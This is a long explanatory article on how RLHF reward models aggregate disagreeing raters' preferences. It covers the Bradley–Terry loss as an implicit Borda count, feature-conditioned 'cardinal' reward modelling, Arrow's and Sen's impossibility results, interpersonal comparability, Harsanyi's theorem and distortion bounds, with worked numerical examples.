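# Reward models that take rater features as inputs, and cardinal reward modelling for groups of raters

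## How reward models learn from many raters, and the proposal to add rater features

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to an AI system's outputs. Developers train it on judgements of such outputs by human raters, also called annotators or evaluators, and then use its scores to train the AI system. This method is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

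A conventional reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one score for everybody. A feature-conditioned reward model also takes recorded facts about a rater, such as age, country or stated values, and predicts the rating that a person of that kind would give. The developer can then use an explicit rule to combine the predictions for many kinds of people. Many such rules exist in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

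### How a reward model learns from comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first take a language model trained to continue internet text and train it to answer questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer training process. Developers can train on answers that a program checks for mathematics and code, while preferences matter most for qualities such as tone or clarity, which have no single correct answer.

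Raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt, because people can often recognise the better answer without being able to write it. In some interfaces, they also rate how much better it is on a five- or eight-point scale. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone reduces these judgements to two labels, chosen and rejected, before training.

To turn these choices into scores, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model assumes that

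P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 means a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

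Loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below, in which case training changes the scores much more. Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any predicted probability. Inverting the formula gives the score gap that best fits the raters' choices, which is ln(p / (1 − p)) if a share p of them prefers A.

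### What happens when raters disagree

This loss does not record who made each choice. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) note in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that RLHF usually uses a reward model that "does not distinguish between people", and they think this is unlikely to be a good design where people have much to disagree about. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this design treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting answers as noisy observations of one shared truth.

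Suppose equal numbers of younger and older raters compare two responses to a prompt, A and B, and 80% of the younger raters prefer A but only 40% of the older raters do. A reward model trained only on the younger raters' judgements would score A above B by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. For the older raters alone, the difference would be ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, which puts B ahead. A pooled reward model is trained on all the judgements with no information about who gave them, so it fits the overall share of 60% and gives a difference of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. This is far too small for the younger raters and has the wrong sign for the older ones.

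More data would not help, because a population in which everyone chooses A 60% of the time produces the same gap of 0.41. The pooled score therefore cannot show whether raters share a weak preference or disagree with each other. The score also depends on who is recruited. If three quarters of the raters were older, the overall share would be 50% and the gap would be zero, even though no one's preferences had changed.

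Later training can magnify a small gap in reward. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the final probability of a response is proportional to its probability before RLHF multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. A gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5 when β = 1, and by about 7.6 when β = 5. If A and B were equally likely before RLHF, older users would get A about 88% of the time at β = 5, even though most of them prefer B.

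Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity a case of "hidden context", information that affects the judgement but isn't given to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. In an invented example, mentioning the grant might make an answer 1 point less useful to 80% of students and 20 points more useful to the other 20%. Students would gain 3.2 points on average, but the pooled score gap would be ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, against mentioning the grant.

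Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on a real dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They gave their reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of cases, one trained on the harmlessness half in 3.7%, and one trained on both in 25.1%. Because raters applied a different standard in each half, the experiment shows the effect of combining two standards in one score, not how much groups of people differ.

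### The voting rule inside a pooled reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters disagree, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on their pooled comparisons ranks responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores, provided that the model can give any response any score and has unlimited data. These scores come from the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. It gives an option one point for every rival that each voter ranks below it, so an option's score is proportional to the chance that a randomly chosen voter prefers it to a randomly chosen rival.

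The proof is short. Raising the score of a response y changes the loss in proportion to the difference between the share of comparisons that the reward model predicts y will win and the share that y actually wins. At the best-fitting scores r* this difference is zero for every response, so

Borda(y) = average over rivals z of σ(r*(y) − r*(z)).

The right-hand side rises with r*(y) and depends on nothing else about y. So one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to Zermelo and list Bradley and Terry among those who later rediscovered it.

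The choice of rule can decide the winner. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example in which 23 voters rank three options:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

C wins the Borda count with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A, even though C has the fewest first-place votes and 13 of the 23 voters prefer B to C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers its votes, elects A. Ranked pairs, which gives priority to the largest head-to-head majorities, elects B. If these voters were raters and compared every pair equally often, an unrestricted pooled reward model would give C the highest score.

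That outcome can be defended, because the Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some admire and others reject, although critics object that it rewards blandness. Raters can also sometimes gain by misreporting what they prefer, and adding paraphrases of one answer to the candidates can shift the scores of the rest. A developer might accept these weaknesses after comparing the Borda count with other voting rules, but the standard recipe doesn't include that comparison. Some developers take a majority vote among raters before training, which looks like data cleaning but can change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that the reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majorities an option wins. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) treats reward learning as a problem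 of preference aggregation and judges it by the standards that social choice theorists apply to voting rules.

The theorem only roughly describes actual reward models, which learn from sparse comparisons and must generalise from one response to another. Pooling is also fairly harmless in some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled ranking agrees with a ranking by average utility if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The Pell Grant case does not meet that condition, because opinions differ far more about the grant than about most advice.

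### The proposal to predict first and combine afterwards

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, divide preference modelling into two problems: scoring responses that no rater has seen (generalisation) and deciding how to combine the views of raters who disagree (aggregation). They say RLHF research has dealt almost exclusively with generalisation. An election needs only an aggregation rule because its candidates and voters are fixed, but a reward model must also generalise to an open-ended supply of text.

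Conitzer and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, proposed giving the two jobs to separate components. A model ψ predicts the rating that rater i, with features f_i, would give to response y:

r_i = ψ(x, f_i, y).

The developer then draws up a large set of feature vectors f_1, …, f_N that represents the stakeholder population, meaning the people whom the AI system affects, whether or not any of them worked as raters. A social welfare function W, a rule that turns individual ratings into a collective one, combines the predictions:

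ϱ(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f_1, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y)).

The collective rating ϱ replaces the pooled score, and the reinforcement learning step can stay the same. Without the rater features, ψ is an ordinary reward model.

In the example of the younger and older raters, ψ could recover both gaps, 1.39 for the younger raters and −0.41 for the older ones. A simple average puts A ahead by 0.49. If three quarters of the stakeholders are older, weighting the average to match reduces A's lead to 0.04. The developer can reweight without recruiting new raters. Both averages assume that a point on the younger raters' scale is worth the same as a point on the older raters' scale.

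The paper also describes a simpler approach, in which a jury ranks the responses to each prompt and a rule merges the rankings before a reward model is trained on them. This requires several raters per prompt, while the approach that uses rater features can work with one. For raters who would rather write comments than give numbers, Conitzer and colleagues suggest a second model, φ, which uses the rater's features to convert a comment into ratings for training ψ.

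Conitzer and colleagues sketch this proposal in a position paper, without experiments. They hope that ψ could simulate any rater's ratings, as long as the rater, the prompt and the responses come from the same distribution as the training data. This condition is demanding because the proposal is most attractive when the stakeholders differ from the recruited raters.

### Two meanings of "cardinal reward modelling"

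Social choice theorists call a preference ordinal if it gives only an order and cardinal if it is a number whose size is meaningful. Conitzer and colleagues use "cardinal" in this sense for welfare functions that take ratings as inputs. They also describe a variant in which simulated raters vote on a winning response, and the caption of its diagram refers to "an individual or cardinal reward model".

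Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's co-authors, brought the phrase "cardinal reward modeling" to a wider audience in *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment*, a 2024 post in the newsletter Interconnects. He suggested that developers collect rater features through a simple sign-in form and feed them to the reward model. He used the phrase for then looking at "how a group's features would change a specific input". This wording is loose, because the predicted rating changes while the prompt and response stay fixed, and Lambert told his readers that he was still learning the subject. Read together with the paper, the phrase means predicting numerical ratings for individual raters, or kinds of rater, so that a rule can combine them across people.

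Other researchers use "cardinal" to describe the feedback. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five raters how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one, and trained on more than 25,000 of these amounts. Ordinal feedback records correcting dangerous medical advice and correcting a spelling mistake as one win each, and they wanted a reward model that could tell the two apart. They say they are not aggregating preferences across people, because their target is the developer's preference alone. Meta also used strength of preference for Llama 2, adding a term to the loss that required a wider score gap where raters had marked a bigger difference. According to Lambert, Meta dropped this term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

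A project can be cardinal in only one of the two senses. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a small set of shared reward functions from plain comparisons and fits each rater's own mixture of them, so it produces separate reward scores for each rater from ordinal feedback. Whitfill and Slocum use cardinal feedback but fit one reward function to all of it.

### The order of the work

To build a feature-conditioned reward model for a group, the developer first decides what its scores must mean. Adding one person's rating to another's requires a common scale, which Bradley–Terry scores do not provide by themselves. This decision determines what to ask raters, including whether they say only which response is better or also by how much. The developer must also choose which facts about the raters to record, and then trains ψ. The developer can then change one feature while holding the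 prompt and responses fixed, see how far the predicted preference moves, and test on fresh judgements whether the features improve prediction at all. The developer chooses W and the population to apply it to last, because even a well-chosen W will carry the errors of ψ into the AI system's training.

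## What social choice theory requires before ratings can be added up

Averaging younger and older raters' ratings makes sense only if a point represents the same amount on both groups' scales. Social choice theorists call this kind of assumption interpersonal comparability. It comes in several strengths, and the strength a developer accepts determines which rules they can use to combine ratings.

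### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked what a group can do without any comparability. He looked for a rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists his five conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
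- **Ordering:** the collective ranking compares every pair of options and never runs in a circle.
- **Weak Pareto principle:** if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single person whose preferences always prevail.

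Arrow proved that no rule meets all five. Majority voting on each pair of options fails the ordering condition. Of the 23 voters in the earlier example, 12 prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C and 15 prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Borda count, which a pooled reward model follows implicitly, always gives an ordering but fails independence. In the encyclopedia's example with 15 voters, z beats x by 52 points to 51. One voter then changes their ranking from y, x, z, w to x, y, w, z. That voter still ranks x above z, but x now beats z by 52 to 51.

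Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF. He concluded that no unique voting rule allows developers to train AI systems while treating every rater equally, and he recommended that they publish the rule they use. The recommendation is sensible, but the conclusion goes further than the theorem, because majority voting and the Borda count both treat raters equally and each violates a different condition. Dai and Fleisig warn against reading the theorem as proof that direct public input is unworkable, because the context determines which conditions are worth keeping. Conitzer and colleagues take the general lesson for rankings to be that independence has to be dropped.

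Arrow's framework also leaves out how strongly people feel. Suppose one rater slightly prefers an answer with a joke, and another finds the joke deeply insulting. Arrow's inputs would be two opposite rankings, which don't show that the second rater has more at stake. He left out strength of preference on purpose, because he held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", a view he took from the neoclassical economics of his time.

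Whether that restriction is reasonable depends on what the rule is for. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) distinguishes political decisions from social evaluation. In an election, officials must accept preferences as voters state them and expect some voters to manipulate the result. An observer who evaluates outcomes on ethical grounds can use other information, including judgements about who gains more. A developer who combines predicted ratings is closer to the observer, but raters, like voters, may have reasons to exaggerate.

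### Why numbers alone don't help

In 1970, Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework by giving each person a numerical function over the options instead of a ranking. A rule called a social welfare functional turns these functions into a collective ranking. Sen then asked which features of the numbers carry information. The same length can be written in centimetres or inches, for example, and a sound rule should give the same result either way. An assumption about comparability therefore amounts to a list of permitted rescalings, which are changes to the numbers that must leave the collective ranking unchanged.

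Sen found that Arrow's result still holds with cardinal ratings if each person's scale is separate. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives a short proof. Suppose the unit and starting point of each person's scale are arbitrary, so that r_i and a_i·r_i + b_i contain the same information for any positive a_i and any b_i. If someone rates A at 9 and B at 7, multiplying by 50 and subtracting 350 turns these ratings into 100 and 0, and other choices of a_i and b_i can produce any other pair in which A is higher. Under independence, the collective order of A and B can depend only on each person's ratings of those two options. If that order must also stay the same under every such rescaling, it can depend only on which option each person rates higher, so Arrow's result applies.

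A developer could train a feature-conditioned reward model ψ to predict every group's ratings to two decimal places and still have no basis for adding them across groups.

The three conditions that reduce the problem to lists of ratings are universal domain, independence and Pareto indifference, which requires a tie between two options if each person rates both the same. All three are easy to accept in this setting. Blackorby and Bossert report that a rule meets them exactly when it compares options using only their lists of individual ratings. The collective rating ϱ has this form because the welfare function W computes it for each response from the predicted ratings of that response alone. Choosing W then means deciding, for example, whether (9, 9, 1) is better than (7, 7, 3).

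### Four ways to combine a list of ratings

Let r_1, …, r_n be the ratings that n equally large groups give to a response.

The **utilitarian mean** is (r_1 + … + r_n) / n. A point counts the same whoever receives it.

The **Nash product** is the groups' ratings multiplied together, r_1 × … × r_n, where every rating is positive. It comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, where each party's number is its gain over having no agreement. The product depends on proportional changes, so doubling one group's rating makes up for halving another's.

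The **maximin rule** scores a response by its lowest rating, min(r_1, …, r_n). Philosophers associate it with John Rawls, who applied it to basic goods such as income and rights rather than to welfare. Leximin refines the rule by breaking ties with the second-lowest rating, then the third-lowest, and so on.

The **isoelastic family** links these rules through one parameter, ε ≥ 0, which sets how much priority low ratings receive:

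W_ε = (1/n) Σ r_i^(1−ε) / (1 − ε) for ε ≠ 1, and W_1 = (1/n) Σ ln r_i.

At ε = 0 this is the mean. At ε = 1 it ranks responses in the same order as the Nash product, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As ε grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin. An extra point for a group with rating r adds to the total in proportion to r^(−ε). With ε = 1, a point for a group with rating 1 counts nine times as much as a point for a group with rating 9, and with ε = 2 it counts 81 times as much.

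The family requires positive ratings once ε reaches 1, but reward scores are often negative. The Kolm–Pollak family, which Blackorby and Bossert also describe, accepts any numbers. It ranks responses by −Σ e^(−γr_i) for a positive γ, and also ranges from the mean (as γ approaches 0) to maximin (as γ grows). Its weakness is that the effect of γ depends on the rating unit, so changing from a five-point to a ten-point scale alters how much priority low ratings get.

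### Which comparisons each rule needs

In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers examined how assumptions about comparability narrow the choice of rule, and other economists soon extended their results. The table lists the main cases. All multipliers are positive, and a subscript i means the number may differ between groups.

| What the developer takes to be meaningful | Permitted rescaling | Rules that survive |
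|---|---|---|
| Order within each group | A separate increasing function for each group | Dictatorship only |
| Order and differences within each group | a_i·r_i + b_i | Dictatorship only |
| Levels across groups | The same increasing function for all groups | Maximin, leximin, median |
| Differences across groups | a·r_i + b_i | Mean |
| Levels and differences across groups | a·r_i + b | Mean, maximin, leximin, median |
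| Levels, differences and a common zero | a·r_i | The above and the isoelastic family |
| A zero for each group, but no common unit | a_i·r_i, with all ratings positive | Nash product |

To use the mean, a developer must be able to say, for example, that the younger raters gain twice as much from a change as the older raters lose, but not who was better off to begin with. To use maximin, the developer must be able to say which group is worse off, but not by how much. The Nash product needs neither comparison. It escapes Sen's impossibility result because using it rules out adding a constant to anyone's ratings, so zero has to stand for something real.

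The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more modest possibility, in which the only meaningful information about a person's utility is whether it is above or below zero. That is enough for a head-count rule, which prefers the option with fewer people below zero. A developer could apply this rule by asking raters only whether a response is acceptable.

Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that, when both levels and differences of ratings are fully comparable between three or more people, only leximin and rules that follow the sum wherever the sums differ meet four further conditions. The rule must treat everybody alike, approve any change that benefits someone and harms no one, ignore people whom the choice doesn't affect, and not always side with the better-off person in a conflict between two. If the developer also requires that tiny changes in ratings never cause a jump in the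 ranking, only the sum remains.

The median is still meaningful wherever levels are comparable, and it is harder to manipulate than the mean. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three raters whose honest ratings of a response are 3, 6 and 6. If the first rater reports 0 instead of 3, the mean falls from 5 to 4, nearer to what that rater wants, but the median stays at 6. However, the median ignores how far the other ratings lie from the middle.

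Scores from a Bradley–Terry model don't meet the requirements in most rows of the table. They have no fixed zero, which rules out maximin, the Nash product and the isoelastic family (except the mean) unless other information supplies one. The mean needs no zero, but it does need a common unit, and the Bradley–Terry unit reflects how consistently people choose. If 88% of one group and 73% of another prefer A to B, the score gaps between A and B are about 2 and 1. The first group then has twice the influence on the average, even if its members care no more than the second group's do.

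### The same ratings under different rules and scales

Suppose three equally large groups rate three responses. Response X gets (9, 9, 1), Y gets (7, 7, 3) and Z gets (4, 4, 4). The table shows the results under the three rules, first with these ratings and then after two changes to the third group's scale.

| Third group's ratings | Rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | Mean | 6.33 | 5.67 | 4.00 | X |
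| As given | Product | 81 | 147 | 64 | Y |
| As given | Maximin | 1 | 3 | 4 | Z |
| Multiplied by 5 | Mean | 7.67 | 9.67 | 9.33 | Y |
| Multiplied by 5 | Product | 405 | 735 | 320 | Y |
| Multiplied by 5 | Maximin | 5 | 7 | 4 | Y |
| Raised by 10 | Mean | 9.67 | 9.00 | 7.33 | X |
| Raised by 10 | Product | 891 | 637 | 224 | X |
| Raised by 10 | Maximin | 9 | 7 | 4 | X |

With the original ratings, each rule has a different winner. In the isoelastic family, X wins for ε below about 0.48, Y wins from there to about 4.5, and Z wins above that. Two developers who both give some priority to the worst-off group could therefore train their systems towards different answers.

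Multiplying the third group's ratings by 5 changes the winner under the mean from X to Y, because the group's two-point preference for Y over X becomes a ten-point preference. Every response's product becomes five times larger, so Y still wins under the product. Adding 10 to the group's original ratings raises every mean by the same amount, so X still wins under the mean. The winner under the product changes from Y to X, because the ratio of the group's ratings for Y and X falls from 3/1 to 13/11. The maximin winner changes in both cases, because maximin compares the level of the third group's ratings with the other groups' levels.

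Whether these switches are errors depends on what the new numbers represent. The third group may use only a narrow band of the scale, in which case multiplying by 5 corrects a difference in reporting. Or its members may have five times as much at stake as they first indicated, in which case the mean should reflect that. We can't tell which has happened from the ratings alone. The philosopher Jacob Nebel's framework separates real changes in well-being from changes in the unit of measurement, which Sen's numerical framework does not do directly.

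One option is to rescale each group's ratings so that its worst response gets 0 and its best gets 1, and then add them. This removes any effect of multiplying one group's scale or adding to it, but it breaks independence. In the example, the totals are 2.00 for X, 1.87 for Y and 1.00 for Z. Now add a fourth response, V, with ratings (0, 0, 1), so that no group rates any response lower than V. The first two groups' scales stretch to include V, their preference for X over Y shrinks, and the totals become 2.00 for X, 2.22 for Y and 1.89 for Z. Adding V has changed the winner from X to Y. This is awkward for a reward model, which has no fixed set of candidates to define best and worst.

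Stretching the scales also involves a moral judgement, because it treats everyone's best option as equally good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether it is fair to equate the welfare of a modest person who is content with cheap food with that of someone who is satisfied only by caviar. Raters could differ in the same way, with some satisfied by a brief, correct answer and others only by a long one tailored carefully to them.

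### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The results so far show when ratings can be added, but they don't give a developer who accepts full comparability a reason to prefer the mean to maximin. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known reason in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He considered choices between lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. This setting suits language models, which usually generate text partly at random. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that the options for collective choice could be probability distributions over responses.

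Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory. There is then a function u_i such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average value of u_i, weighted by probability.
2. The collective preference obeys the same axioms, so it has a utility function U of its own.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective preference is indifferent too.

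The premises imply that U = w_1·u_1 + … + w_n·u_n + c for some weights w_i and a constant c. If we strengthen the third premise to the strong Pareto principle, we can choose weights that are all positive.

The third premise implies that the collective value of a lottery depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two lotteries, and the second premise implies that the collective value is too. For any other probability, both are the corresponding weighted averages. Only a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities, plus a constant, has this property.

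Multiplying utilities instead of adding them, as the Nash product does, breaks one of the premises. Suppose two people face a coin toss between outcomes with utilities (9, 1) and (1, 9). Each expects 5, so each is indifferent between the toss and a certain (5, 5). A planner who maximises the expected product values the toss at 9 and the certain outcome at 25, which breaks the third premise. If the planner instead multiplies the expected utilities, both are worth 25. But then the toss is worth more than either of its possible results, which are worth 9 each, and this breaks the second premise.

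The economist Peter Diamond defended this last pattern in 1967. When only one of two people can receive a benefit, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright, even though the outcomes are equally good. Anyone who agrees has a reason to reject the second premise, and without that premise the theorem doesn't require them to add.

Harsanyi's theorem can justify a weighted sum of utilities, but its three premises don't determine how much each person counts or how to compare utilities between people. Multiplying the third person's utilities by 5 and dividing their weight, w_3, by 5 leaves the collective ranking unchanged. Harsanyi also had to assume impartiality and a common unit of utility across people to get equal weights.

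### The Sen–Weymark objection and the replies

Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi's utilities represent only preferences between lotteries. John Weymark developed the point in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen Debate on Utilitarianism* (1991). Utilitarians want to add up welfare, but the three premises don't make u_i a measure of welfare. u_i could be a nonlinear transformation of welfare.

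For example, suppose a person's utility is the square root of their welfare. They are then indifferent between a certain welfare of 4 and a coin toss between 1 and 9, which has an average of 5, because the expected utility is 2 either way. Now compare welfare levels of (4.5, 4.5) and (1, 9) for two such people. Total welfare is 9 in the first case and 10 in the second, so a utilitarian prefers the second. Harsanyi's sum of utilities is about 4.24 in the first and 4 in the second, so it favours the first. In terms of welfare, this sum is the isoelastic rule with ε = 0.5. A person who gives priority to the worse-off could therefore accept every premise of the theorem, and the weighted sum, without being a utilitarian.

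Harsanyi replied that the risks people take show how much they want things. Someone who accepts a 50% chance of losing B to gain A reveals something about the relative importance of A and B, and Harsanyi saw no better evidence of strength of preference. Critics answer that these choices may also reflect a dislike of risk. A cautious person and a bold one could get the same benefit from an outcome and still make different bets.

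Others question whether the critics have a rival measure. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome suggests that amounts of good may get their meaning from how we weigh them against each other, including under uncertainty. Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi along similar lines in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (2017). She argues that ordinary talk of well-being doesn't already refer to one precise quantity. If so, u_i's failure to match such a quantity is not a fault in the theorem, and using u_i as the measure is a legitimate way to make a vague idea exact.

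The disagreement depends on whether "twice as much welfare" means anything before someone specifies how to measure welfare. If it does, the Sen–Weymark objection holds, and Harsanyi's sum may differ from the utilitarian one. Greaves's reply seems right for anyone who has no independent measure, but it is little help to a developer with ordinary rating data. Someone who clicks "7 out of 10" hasn't chosen between lotteries, and a Bradley–Terry score reflects how predictable choices are rather than attitudes to risk. Harsanyi's theorem therefore doesn't support averaging such numbers, even if he was right about utilities.

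### What a developer must decide before collecting data

d'Aspremont and Gevers describe a preparation stage in which the observer selects numbers that are comparable across people. They add that other observers may disagree with the selection, and that the theory can't resolve the dispute. For a developer, this stage comes before the first rater sees a question.

The developer first decides what a rating measures, which could be the benefit to the rater, the rater's view of what is good for everyone, or a judgement of accuracy. d'Aspremont and Gevers note that the numbers in a social welfare functional needn't be utilities, so any of these is legitimate. But it isn't legitimate to add one group's benefits to another group's judgements of accuracy. The choice also affects how hard it is to compare ratings between people. Private feelings are difficult to compare, whereas resources or time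 saved have units that everyone shares.

The developer needs at least a provisional choice of W, because the rule determines which parts of the scale the questions must fix. The mean requires a common unit, which could come from one of the methods for eliciting strength of preference. Maximin requires points on the scale with descriptions that mean the same to every group. The Nash product requires a natural zero, such as "no better than getting no answer", and ratings that stay above it. Most of the isoelastic family requires both a common zero and a common unit, and the developer must also choose ε. Ratings cannot determine ε, because it expresses how much priority the worst-off group should have.

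A developer can test these decisions on invented ratings before paying for real ones. The developer lists the rescalings that would leave the meaning of the ratings unchanged, noting whether each can be applied to one group alone or only to all groups together, then applies them and sees whether the winning response changes. If it does, the developer must pick another rule or ask raters a question that fixes the scale.

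## Collecting feedback that shows how strongly raters prefer

Most preference datasets record only which of two responses a rater chose. These choices don't establish a common unit or zero point for the ratings, so a developer who wants to combine ratings across people must collect more information or rely on assumptions.

### What a choice between two responses leaves out

Suppose rater i gets utility u_i(y) from response y and chooses between y and y' with probability

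P(i prefers y to y') = σ(η_i·(u_i(y) − u_i(y'))).

The positive number η_i describes how consistently the rater acts on a difference in utility. The rater picks almost at random when η_i is near zero and nearly always picks the response with higher utility when η_i is high.

As with any Bradley–Terry scores, adding a constant c_i to all of the rater's utilities changes nothing, because it cancels in the difference u_i(y) − u_i(y'). The constant can differ between prompts. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) fixes the constant by requiring the utilities to sum to zero, which is a convention rather than something learned from the data.

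We also can't determine the size of the utility gap, because multiplying the rater's utilities by 4 and dividing η_i by 4 leaves every probability unchanged. For example, a gap of 1 with η_i = 2 and a gap of 4 with η_i = 0.5 both give σ(2), or 88%. Repeating the question more times would estimate the product of η_i and the gap more precisely, but would not separate the two.

A feature-conditioned reward model ψ trained on such choices therefore learns η_i·u_i(y) + c_i at best. Suppose one rater prefers A by 1 unit of utility and has η = 2, while another prefers B by 4 units and has η = 0.5. The predicted gaps are +2 and −2, which sum to zero, although total utility favours B by 3. Adding ψ across raters gives more weight to those who choose more consistently.

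When a reward model predicts for a group, the fitted gap also depends on how much the members agree. If every member chooses with perfect consistency and 88% of them favour A, the gap is again 2. A group that agrees about something trivial can therefore outweigh a group that is split over something serious. Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, so in practice the reward model has to infer the 88% from similar pairs.

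### How much average utility can be lost

A developer could simply assume that η is the same for everyone. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, make this assumption, restrict utilities to the range from 0 to 1, and work out how badly a method can still do if it sees only pooled comparisons. They measure the loss by distortion, a concept from social choice theory:

distortion = best attainable average utility / average utility that the method achieves.

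A distortion of 1 means that raters get the highest average utility they could have had, and a distortion of 2 means that they get half of that. A method's overall distortion is its highest distortion across all possible populations of raters, given unlimited data.

Some loss is unavoidable because the logistic curve flattens. With η = 5, a utility gap of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the better response from 50% to 62%. A gap ten times as large raises it from 50% to 99%, an increase only about four times as large. The overall shares therefore under-represent strong preferences.

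The proof that no rule can avoid this uses a population with a small minority who have strong preferences. With η = 5, 20% of raters have utility 1 for response a and 0 for every other response. The remaining 80% have utility 0 for a and 0.1 for each of the others. Raters then split almost exactly 50:50 on every pair of responses, including pairs that contain a. Average utility is about 0.20 for a and 0.08 for any other response, but with one anonymous comparison per rater, nothing in the data distinguishes a from the rest. If there are many responses, a rule will almost always choose a different one and get about 40% of the average utility that a would give.

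Gölz and colleagues show that with one comparison per rater and many responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D(η) = (η/2)·(1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is 2.5 for η = 5 and 5.0 for η = 10. For the Borda count, which a pooled reward model implicitly follows, they prove an upper limit of D(η)², or 6.4 for η = 5. They also show that its worst case is always above D(η) and, for large η, is at least about η, twice the best possible value. The best value is achievable. Maximal lotteries, a voting rule that picks responses at random with carefully chosen probabilities, reaches D(η) exactly. So does its counterpart in AI training, Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model whose answers no permitted rival can beat more than half the time on average.

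The gap widens in actual training because developers keep the language model close to its original version. Under this limit, the worst-case distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with η, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same. In the example behind this result, nearly all comparisons involve a response c that the original model almost never produces. Training must in effect choose between a and b, whose scores depend mostly on how each does against c. Response b can score higher because a tiny minority loves it, even though a has far higher average utility.

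These are worst cases and do not show how much utility a typical population loses. They are also optimistic because they assume a shared η. If η could vary freely, a consistent group with almost nothing at stake could outvote an inconsistent group with a great deal at stake, and distortion would have no upper limit.

Rater features can correct the error caused by pooling raters. If a recorded feature identified the 20% minority in the example, ψ would predict a gap of 5 in favour of a for them and 0.5 against it for everyone else. The weighted average would then correctly favour a by 0.6. This works only because η is the same for both groups, so features can't correct the error caused by unequal consistency.

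### What a second question to the same rater reveals

Ranking responses by mean utility requires only average utilities, while rules that favour the worst-off also require information about how utilities are spread. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies how many questions each rater must answer to provide this information. The paper represents each response as a list of numbers (an embedding) and each rater as a list of weights. A rater's utility for a response is the sum of each number times its matching weight.

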